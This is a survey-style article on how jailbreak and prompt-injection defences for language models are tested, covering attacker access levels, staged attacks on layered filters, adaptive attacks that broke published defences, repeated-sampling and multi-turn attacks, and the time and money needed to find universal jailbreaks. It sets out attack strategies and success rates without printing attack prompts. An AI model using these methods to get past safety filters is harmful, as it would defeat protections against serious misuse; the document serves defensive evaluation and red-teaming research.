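How easily someone can find a jailbreak depends partly on what they can see of the system while they search. Researchers usually distinguish *black-box* access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, from *white-box* access, where the attacker can also read the model's weights, activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and gradients. Some surveys add *grey-box* access for cases in between. *SoK* (2025), for example, uses the term for an attacker who sees a few extra signals, such as token probabilities.

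Each label covers very different attackers. The black-box attacker in *SoK* (2026), a later survey with the same short title, may also practise on other models, which takes far more skill than typing into a chat window. The labels also combine what the attacker can observe of the model with what the attacker knows about the defence. For example, someone with an ordinary account may have read the paper that describes a company's filter, while someone who has downloaded an open model has every weight but may not know which filter a company runs in front of it.

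### The access ladder

A list of what the attacker can see is more informative than the labels.

| The attacker has | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Text replies only | Whether an attempt worked |
| Token probabilities | How close a failed attempt came |
| The system prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model |
| Visible reasoning | The model's stated grounds for complying or refusing |
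| Knowledge of which filter blocked a request | Which part of the defence still stands in the way |
| A similar open model | Practice that the target's owner cannot see |
| Activations and gradients | How each change to the input affects the model's internals |

The levels are roughly ordered, and an attacker can skip some. Anyone can practise on an open model, even someone who has never sent the target a message.

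An attacker who sees only a model's text replies can still get past its safeguards. Anthropic's models have filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, that are meant to catch dangerous questions about biology. People spent about 3,700 hours attacking one version and found one universal jailbreak. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, later used an automated search to attack the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The search received one bit of feedback per query: whether the system flagged it. They attacked the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same way.

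Both filters failed on biology questions that were not used in the search. Replies scored zero on a rubric of technical details without an attack, while the non-empty replies from GPT-5 scored 75.6% on average with it. Those from Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.5%, or 68% once the researchers added simple follow-up prompting. The attack also needed a basic human-made jailbreak for the models themselves, and hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans.

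Token probabilities make this kind of search easier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attacker who sees these probabilities can tell that a change helped slightly even though the model still refused. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) treats access to them as a separate setting, between text-only and white-box. A filter's confidence score helps the attacker in a similar way.

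An attacker who obtains the system prompt sees more of the model's input and also learns which rules to get around, since developers often write part of the defence into the prompt.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effect of visible reasoning in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools to carry out a user's task. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that write text into the last tool's reply, share notes and keep revising the text. The attacker wins if the model then makes a particular unrelated tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target model resisted the first 150 attempts.

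| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning hidden | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning visible | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 68 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 92 | 87 |

Seeing the reasoning helped the attacker against every target, though a difference of two scenarios in a hundred could be chance. Using a stronger attacking model helped more in all four rows. A tester who used the weaker attacker and kept the reasoning hidden would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score.

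In principle, an attacker never does worse for having more access, because they can ignore the extra information. Let V(K) be the highest success rate that any attacker can reach with knowledge and access K, on a fixed budget. Then:

$$K \subseteq K' \;\Rightarrow\; V(K) \le V(K')$$

Testers measure only the success of the attacks they have, not V itself. With language models, the attacks that use the most access are often not the best ones. The Circuit Breakers defence trains a model to interrupt its own processing when it starts to produce something harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG, a well-known attack that follows the model's gradients, got none of 60 harmful requests past this defence. The paper's own attack, which saw only text replies, succeeded on 62%.

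Other attackers have broken the same defence. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% success on a different set of requests by training a model to write the attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% by altering the numbers that represent the input inside the model. A tester with full white-box access who ran only GCG would have found no weakness. In work on images, this pattern suggests gradient masking. With text, a simpler possible explanation is that gradients are a poor guide to which word to change.

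Some defences read a model's activations to detect harmful output. An attacker with the highest level of access can use gradients to search for inputs that yield harmful text while the activations look harmless, which an attacker who sees only text replies cannot do. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Bailey and colleagues used this method to bypass leading defences that monitor activations.

### Attacking a layered defence

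Companies often put several safeguards in a row, so a harmful request has to get past all of them. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, FAR.AI and AISI, 2025) studies how well such a pipeline holds up when the attacker can tell its parts apart. It describes the attacker's access on two axes. *Opacity* is whether the attacker sees only yes-or-no verdicts or can read the weights. *Separability* is how much access the attacker has to individual components. In a separable pipeline, the attacker can query each filter alone. In a semi-separable one, they see only which component blocked a request, and in an inseparable one, they see only that the request failed.

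The target was an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one filter checking requests and another checking replies. Each filter was Google's Gemma 2 model, given instructions and a few examples. The team set the filters so strictly that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, too many for most real services. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests for severely harmful help that has no innocent use. An attack counted as successful only if a grader gave the reply the highest harmfulness score.

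PAP, an existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively, never succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack succeeded on 71% of requests in its best run. It relied on semi-separable access, which means the attacker can tell which component blocked a request and can therefore work on the components one at a time. If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell whether the part of the attack that beat one component is still working. At the time, Claude Opus 4's interface showed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

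The jump from 0% to 71% reflects more than the value of that information, because PAP also wasn't designed for pipelines. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that value alone. The researchers developed an attack on a stand-in pipeline that they controlled completely, with filters built on a different model and simpler instructions, and then used it on the original target. This *transfer* attack succeeded on 33% of requests.

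The researchers obtained that figure using access that the intended attacker, who cannot tell the target's components apart, would not have. To save time, they chose the most promising candidates by testing them against the target's individual filters. They expect that an attacker could choose by trying combinations on the whole pipeline instead. The transferred attack also needs a reply filter that waits for the complete reply, and would not work against one that checks the text as the model writes it.

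McKenzie and colleagues recommend limiting what attackers can learn and access. A company can make every refusal look the same, whichever component caused it, and can run each request through all the filters even after one has blocked it, so that response times don't reveal which one did. It can also keep its filters, and similar ones, out of open releases and public moderation tools. It is harder to stop attackers from practicing on a substitute filter, though training the real filter on private data should make the two less alike.

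### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A *static* test uses attack texts that someone wrote before seeing the defence. The tester learns whether the defence stops those texts, but its designers may have trained it on many of them. Carlini and colleagues called for adaptive tests of image classifiers in 2019, but by 2025 most papers on language-model defences were again reporting results on fixed lists of attacks.

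Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions re-tested twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to break it: following gradients, training an attacker model by trial and error, or running an automated search in which a language model proposes changes. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

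| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt stresses the user's task | Over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised prompt discourages harmful replies | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against attacks | 96% |
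| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of the input | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | A hidden second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for agents that use tools, the fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and as little as 1% against the two defences in the first row. Readers can't use the table to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. The attackers who faced the detectors also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. But the team checked all the successful attacks by hand, so the results don't come from an easily fooled grader.

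The MELON result shows the effect of knowing the defence separately from the effect of having access to the model. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from an injected instruction. This relies on the attacker not knowing about the neutral task. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, by finding texts by chance that worked only in the run with the user's request. Once the attacker had MELON's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. Secrecy had stopped some attacks, but MELON had looked strong mostly because the earlier tests were weak.

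The description "tested against adaptive attacks" does not specify how hard the test was. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on a small open model. All three did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is a high success rate, though still well below what Nasr and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different models, test cases and attackers.

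Human contestants were the most successful attackers in 2025. Nasr and colleagues compared them with an automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios and the contestants in all of them, though this compares one search with the combined results of hundreds of people.

By autumn 2026, human-written attacks looked much less threatening when reused on newer models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Because these are transfer attacks, the figure is close to a static result. The team's own adaptive attackers got through to Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of the 100 scenarios when they could use their whole budget. Google had switched off the protections outside the model for this test, and the tool calls were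 harmless, so the result measures how well the model itself ignores instructions from the wrong source, not how often an attack on the finished product would hurt someone.

Attackers also do better when they can build on their own successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35 scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon attackers started each one with no record of earlier successes. Giving the attackers a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model made almost no difference. When they could add each new success to the list, the target resisted only 5. A benchmark that treats every scenario as a fresh start misses this advantage, which a real attacker who works on the same model for weeks would have.

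### Should a test assume full knowledge?

Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence. The argument for this assumption has three premises, some stronger than others.

Secrets leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns how it works. An attacker may not need an insider to learn this. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) treats a hidden guardrail as something an attacker can approximate from the outputs it lets through. Models are also poor at keeping secrets. When *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings against an adaptive attacker, all three revealed every secret in the test. The assumption that secrets leak is strong for system prompts and filter rules, and weaker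 for the weights of a large model, which do not appear in its replies.

If an attack built on one model works on another, hiding the second model protects it less. Limbach and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a filter that its provider does not describe. An attacker model trained directly against GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on 85% of requests, according to an automated grader, while one trained only on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. The researchers think training on Qwen worked better because attacks on it succeeded more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. But transfer worked less well between models that differed greatly in robustness, and an attacker trained on a weak model had little success against a strong one. Together with the fall from 71% to 33% in *STACK*, these results suggest that secrecy often reduces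 an attacker's success but does not prevent it.

*Outsiders cannot check a hidden defence.* The defence might be excellent, but if a company reports that attackers failed, and the attackers didn't know what they were facing, readers cannot tell whether they failed because the defence is good or because they lacked information. Nasr and colleagues therefore want companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and want academics to release their defences in a form that others can easily attack.

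If all three hold, testers should assume the attacker has full knowledge because, by the inequality above, a limit on what the best-informed attacker can do also applies to every other attacker. A result against an uninformed attacker gives no such guarantee, and it can stop holding as soon as somebody publishes a description of the defence.

Critics can object that closed services keep their weights secret, so a test that gives the attacker those weights describes an attacker who doesn't exist. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle this, because weights are neither quite the design of a system nor quite its key. Like a key, they don't leak through ordinary use, but a company can't replace leaked weights in minutes, as it could a key. It seems reasonable to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the filters work but doesn't have the weights. Most of the attack success reported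 in *The Attacker Moves Second* would remain under this assumption, because the successful attacks mainly worked on text and scores and did not need gradients.

A second objection is that a defence that fails against someone with full knowledge can still stop most of the people who try. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors are limited but useful against unsophisticated attackers. Davies and colleagues concede something similar about Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic designed to resist less skilled attackers. Their own attack took months of research, and the experienced engineers they asked to rebuild it from the published paper still had substantial work to do. The researchers had withheld details of the attack, which also helped the defender.

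The objection is weaker when one skilled person can do the work for everyone else, because anyone can paste in a leaked universal jailbreak without expertise. A defence's protection against ordinary attackers then depends on how quickly successful attacks spread and how quickly the company notices them, and a single success rate doesn't measure either.

Much of this disagreement arises because people use tests to answer different questions. Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know both. It can find out by running the test twice, once with an attacker who knows the defence and once with an attacker who doesn't, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON. The gap between the two attack success rates measures how much the defence depends on secrecy, and therefore how much protection the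 company could lose in a leak.

### Defences that held

Some defences have survived adaptive attackers, and they tend to work outside the model. The 2026 evaluation that extracted secrets from three commercial models also tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivering it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows in advance what must not get out, and nobody can list every harmful instruction a model might write.

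*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares two kinds of protection in one system. The first is a series of defences against injected instructions, which stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones in tests. The second is a boundary around what the system may do, with a mathematical proof that no text the model reads can authorise an action. All twelve adaptive attempts to get an action authorised failed, including those by an insider with as much information as the tests allowed. Twelve failed attempts are weak evidence on their own, so confidence in the boundary has to come mostly from the proof. The proof covers only actions, so the model can still write something harmful or false.

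An attacker's full knowledge harms a defender least under these conditions, because reading a proven rule tells the attacker what they cannot do. But a program can also perfectly enforce a badly chosen rule, or base its decisions on labels that an attacker can influence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test for these weaknesses. Its attacker knows the policy, tunes attacks against the running monitor, forges the origin of data where possible, and tries to persuade the human user to approve bad actions. The paper names Progent, which limits what an agent's tools may do, and CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's plan, as suitable targets. In June 2026, it described the outcome of a strong test as unknown.

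### The search for a standard attack

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work, and two teams that each design their own attack cannot easily compare results. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, eased this problem for image classifiers. It combines several attacks and has no settings to tune, so anyone can run it on a new defence and compare the result with earlier ones. Limbach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nothing equivalent existed for jailbreaks, and offered a candidate called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO).

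The IHO researchers set six criteria for a standard attack. It should need only black-box access, use little computing power, and transfer to new models and requests. It should draw out seriously harmful answers rather than merely avoid a refusal. Using it on a new defence should take little manual work and few queries, and it should adapt to the target automatically. IHO trains an attacker model on a grader's scores of the target's replies, and the researchers run the same method on every target.

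IHO did best where the defences were strongest. The table shows success on 60 harmful requests, with up to 512 replies per request. The third column shows the best result among the seven comparison attacks.

| Target | IHO | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added defence | 87% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 62% | 32% |
| The same, plus a separate detector | 35% | 13% |
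| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 57% | 42% |

On this evidence, IHO is a good baseline but not yet a measure of the worst case. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers every time with an attack they chose for the purpose. The gap between their result and IHO's is large, though not exact because the request sets and graders differed. Limbach and colleagues could not run that attack for comparison because its code is not public. They call their method "adapting" instead of "adaptive" because it responds to feedback from the target, but nobody studies the defence to find its particular weakness, which is what Carlini and colleagues asked for.

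IHO needs a language model to decide whether a reply is harmful, whereas AutoAttack only has to check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label. An attack trained on the language model's decisions can learn to produce replies that are wrongly graded as harmful. One of the researchers labelled a sample of replies without knowing which attack had produced them. Compared with those labels, automated graders had overstated success by as much as 213%. IHO still outperformed the strongest of the other attacks after the correction.

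Testers also need access to a standard attack, but publishing one helps attackers too. Kurakin and colleagues observe that researchers can rarely repeat an older adaptive attack on a new model, because most teams withhold their code for fear of misuse. The only open attack they could find, from the Prompt Siren toolkit, broke 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's protections on. Their own attack broke 6, with at most 25 queries each. A public standard only as strong as the Prompt Siren attack would have missed most of the known failures. Limbach and colleagues plan to release their code and trained attackers, and argue that this adds little to the jailbreaks already in circulation.

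Once a standard attack is public, developers can also train against it. A defence that withstands the attack may then have learned only to recognise it, which is why Nasr and colleagues warn against making automated attacks a target for defenders.

Outside researchers may not be able to run the test on the systems that matter most. Limbach and colleagues meant to include OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though it had granted them research access for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons and attacked GLM-5.3-Flash instead.

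## How many attempts, how much time and how much money

A real attacker can lose an account, as Limbach and colleagues did, and can also run short of time and money, so a threat model should specify how much the attacker can spend. Studies count the spending in several ways:

- *Queries*: the number of inputs the attacker sends to the target.
- *Turns*: the number of messages the attacker sends in one conversation. Each turn is a query, but the model also sees the earlier turns.
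- *Expert hours*: the time skilled people spend looking for an attack.
- *Dollars*: usually the provider's charges for the queries, though wages and equipment cost money too.
- *Accounts lost*: the number of accounts the provider closes along the way.

An attacker who retrains a model also has to pay for computing power. Attempts, time and money don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers asking a model for a recipe for a lethal mixture. When it refused, they had a program send it thousands of prompts until it complied. That attack used many attempts but may have taken very little of anyone's time.

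### Trying again

Suppose each try at a harmful goal succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$\text{ASR}(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If p is 0.001, a single try almost always fails. The attacker has about a 10% chance of success with 100 tries and a 63% chance with 1,000.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and p differs between goals. Suppose p is 0.002 for half the goals and zero for the other half. The average success rate per try is still 0.001, but the results diverge as the budget grows.

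| Tries per goal | Every goal has p = 0.001 | Half have p = 0.002, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, success can never pass 50%, however many times the attacker tries. A tester who stopped at 100 tries could hardly tell the two cases apart. Testers should therefore publish the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

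The tries must also differ. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending the prompt 1,000 times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. In most of its experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1. The paper also reports how many queries an attacker should expect to need to get the first success. If k of the M stored replies to a request were successes, the first success in a random order comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average, so one success among 99 replies means about 50 queries. This figure excludes requests on which the attack never succeeded, so it can be low even if the attack failed on most requests.

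In the best-known demonstration of repeated attempts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sent new versions until one worked. They used 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand, although they counted any relevant information, even if incomplete, as a success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. With up to 100 altered versions of each request, the rate rose to 41%, and with 10,000 it rose to 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000. An attack with 100 versions on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

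Those models are long out of date, but the way success grew with the number of samples N is still of interest. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 samples and predicted the success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 samples. Across text, images and audio, the predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models. A tester could use this method to estimate the results of a larger attack without running it.

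If every request had the same p, the share of requests still unbroken would shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. Averaging over requests with very different success rates produces slower curves that look like power laws. In 2026, *Escaping Alignment* found no clean power law, and concluded that a reported switch to exponential growth at large N could be an effect of the limited number of requests in the datasets. Hughes and colleagues had suggested that their attack might break any request given enough samples. A fitted curve is weak evidence for this, because after 1,000 tries a request with p = 0.00001 usually looks the same as one with p = 0.

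### What a run of failures shows

If an attack fails n times in a row, p may still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the largest p that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.3%.

A test with the same number of tries as the attacker can't rule out that the attacker will usually succeed, even if every try in the test fails. After 1,000 failures in a row, for example, the success rate per try could still be about 0.3%, which would give an attacker with 1,000 tries a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is at most 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

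The rule also assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of attacks, and that the real attacker will draw from that pool in the same way. An adaptive attacker violates both assumptions by dropping what fails and building on what comes close. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) shows that adapting can help a lot even when the attacks are weak. When a collection was cut to its ten weakest jailbreaks, choosing among them at random succeeded about 20% of the time across 15 models, while algorithms that learned from earlier results which jailbreak to choose succeeded about 50%.

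The queries in an adaptive search depend on one another, so a failed search of 1,000 queries is closer to one trial than to 1,000. The tester could apply the rule to whole searches instead, but few teams have the resources to run many of them. Ten failed searches only show that the chance of success per search is below about 26%, and only for that search method.

### When attempts cost accounts

So far the attacker could keep trying until the budget ran out. Suppose instead that after each failed query the provider closes the account with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is then

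$$\frac{p}{p + b(1-p)} \approx \frac{p}{p+b}$$

If each query has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an account lasts about 100 queries on average, and the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. An attacker who wants to make 1,000 queries, for a 63% chance of success, needs about ten accounts.

Monitoring matters most against attacks that need many queries to the target. Even if the provider caught only one query in a thousand and closed the account each time, a search of hundreds of thousands of queries, like the one by Davies and colleagues, would use up hundreds of accounts. This assumes that closing one account doesn't affect the others. A provider that links accounts by payment details or behaviour may close them all at once. An attacker who practises on an open model first may need only a few queries to the target.

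### One message or a conversation

A tester with 1,000 queries can send 1,000 separate messages or hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. In a conversation, the attacker can respond to a refusal, adopt a role or build up to the harmful request gradually. Cisco, a network and security company, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

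| Model | Success with one message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Anthropic's models ranked best against single-message attacks, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite ranked best when the attack was spread over a conversation. For more than half of the models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by at least 15 percentage points. Cisco recommends that companies have someone review any model with a gap that large before they use it.

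For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the reasoning setting made as much difference as the choice of test. With reasoning off, which is the default, attackers in conversations succeeded 88% of the time, the worst result of all. They succeeded about half as often when Cisco turned reasoning on.

All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than against single messages. The extra turns alone can't explain this, because an attacker allowed ten messages can stop after one, so the best conversational attack is at least as good as the best single message on the same goals. For the Nova models, Cisco's conversations must have used weaker attacks than its single prompts, or pursued different goals. Such differences could also explain part of the gaps for the other models. It would be safest to judge each model by the worse of its two results.

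### Expert hours

AISI measures safeguards by how long its red team (testers who simulate attacks) takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But the effort required had risen sharply for some kinds of request, with a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart.

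Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time behind that ratio rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Companies protected against some harms better than others. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to break, since scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards and don't arrive automatically as models get smarter.

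The newest figure is from May 2026, when The Star reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The target and the kind of request may have been different from those behind the earlier seven-hour figure, and the article doesn't call the attack universal, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. No title in AISI's list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 announces a newer series of times.

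AISI's team also achieves more in an hour than most people would, so a count of hours means little without a description of who worked them. By late 2025 the team had worked on jailbreaks for two years, and it brought that experience to each new model. Outside attackers had needed 3,700 hours to find their one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, though that figure can't be compared directly with AISI's because the defences were different.

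The count also depends on whether it includes the time spent developing a method. The months that Davies and colleagues spent developing their automated attack should be included only if the attacker being modeled doesn't already have the method and would have to invent it.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of attacking leading models from four companies. FAR.AI tested the models in June and July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

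The test used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, so an attacker can't make them harmless by rewording them. A jailbroken open model drafted these questions, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The other half are simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. A jailbreak has to work on both kinds to score well.

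The attacks came from a collection of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone. The rest add something to the prompt (such as a persona), disguise the text, or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks are static, so even the follow-up messages are fixed in advance.

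Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Run the combination on 8 goals, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Run it on 24 new goals, and continue if it again works on at least half.
3. Run it on all 72 goals. If it works on at least 75%, it counts as universal for that model and domain.

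GPT-5.4-mini scored every reply on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful if the reply scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third. To check the grader, five members of the FAR.AI red team labelled 600 replies. By their initial labels, the grader wrongly passed 2.9% of the failed attacks and missed 28.5% of the successful ones. These rates fell to 2.3% and 23.6% after a second, blind review. That review covered only the replies on which grader and human had disagreed, so it could only make the grader look better.

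The grader's missed successes can push a jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on every goal will score about 76% and barely qualify, while one that works on 90% of goals will score about 69% and fail. In biology the grader missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would probably fall short. Misses can't be that frequent for every attack, since ten combinations qualified in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The finding that Grok 4.5 has no universal jailbreak in biology still deserves some caution.

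| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The jailbreaks in this table are universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain tested. That conflicts with the technical report, which found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

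### How FAR.AI computed the price

The $58 and $278 are averages that Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing the amount they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone, the average was $24.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and has no reason to pay for the other 62. The team therefore also modelled someone who takes combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

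$$\text{cost} = \text{price per prompt} \times \text{prompts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}$$

This attacker tries each combination on 8 goals, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise runs it on about 100 prompts to check that it is reliable. If one combination in ten passes the quick check, the attacker sends about 18 prompts per combination on average instead of 103. The formula also raises the cost if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because a random search is less likely to find a single good idea than one of several different ones.

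| Domain | Grok 4.5: with quick check / without | Gemini 3.1 Pro: with quick check / without |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 / $719 | $307 / $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 / $838 | $393 / $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 / $925 | $316 / $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 / $954 | $581 / $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

A universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks costs $24, $206 or $954, depending on how we assume the attacker works. The models rank in the same order under all of these assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices. Timm and colleagues say the prices assume an attacker who already has their tools.

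The team calculated the figure above $14,000 differently, because dividing by zero jailbreaks gives no price. Following the rule of three, they replaced zero in the formula with about three successes. The exact result in most settings is $14,200. It is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it can't show which of them is better defended.

The formula gives an average, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If the true average were $14,200, a random search would have about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. Timm and colleagues therefore claim too much when they read the figure as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that amount.

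The dollar figure also applies only to random search, and the team's results show that a better search can succeed far more often. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. Against Grok 4.5, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to any particular model. All 500 failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence that those models are robust than the dollar figure is.

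### Why FAR.AI calls it a floor

FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets it to give usable help in the five domains. Developers can meet it with defences that others have described publicly and already use, such as separate input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations.

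Failing the standard shows that a model lacks protection that its competitors have, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls a pass "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team left out attacks that adjust to the target, such as Davies and colleagues' automated search, because running them on every goal would have cost too much. These attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The tests covered only misuse through direct chat requests, without agents or tools.

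The grading may, on the other hand, overstate how useful some of the jailbreaks are to an attacker, because nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues to argue that any loss of quality in the answers disappears as models improve, but Zhu and colleagues found only that it shrank. Still, wrong answers are unlikely to explain a difference between 385 jailbreaks and none.
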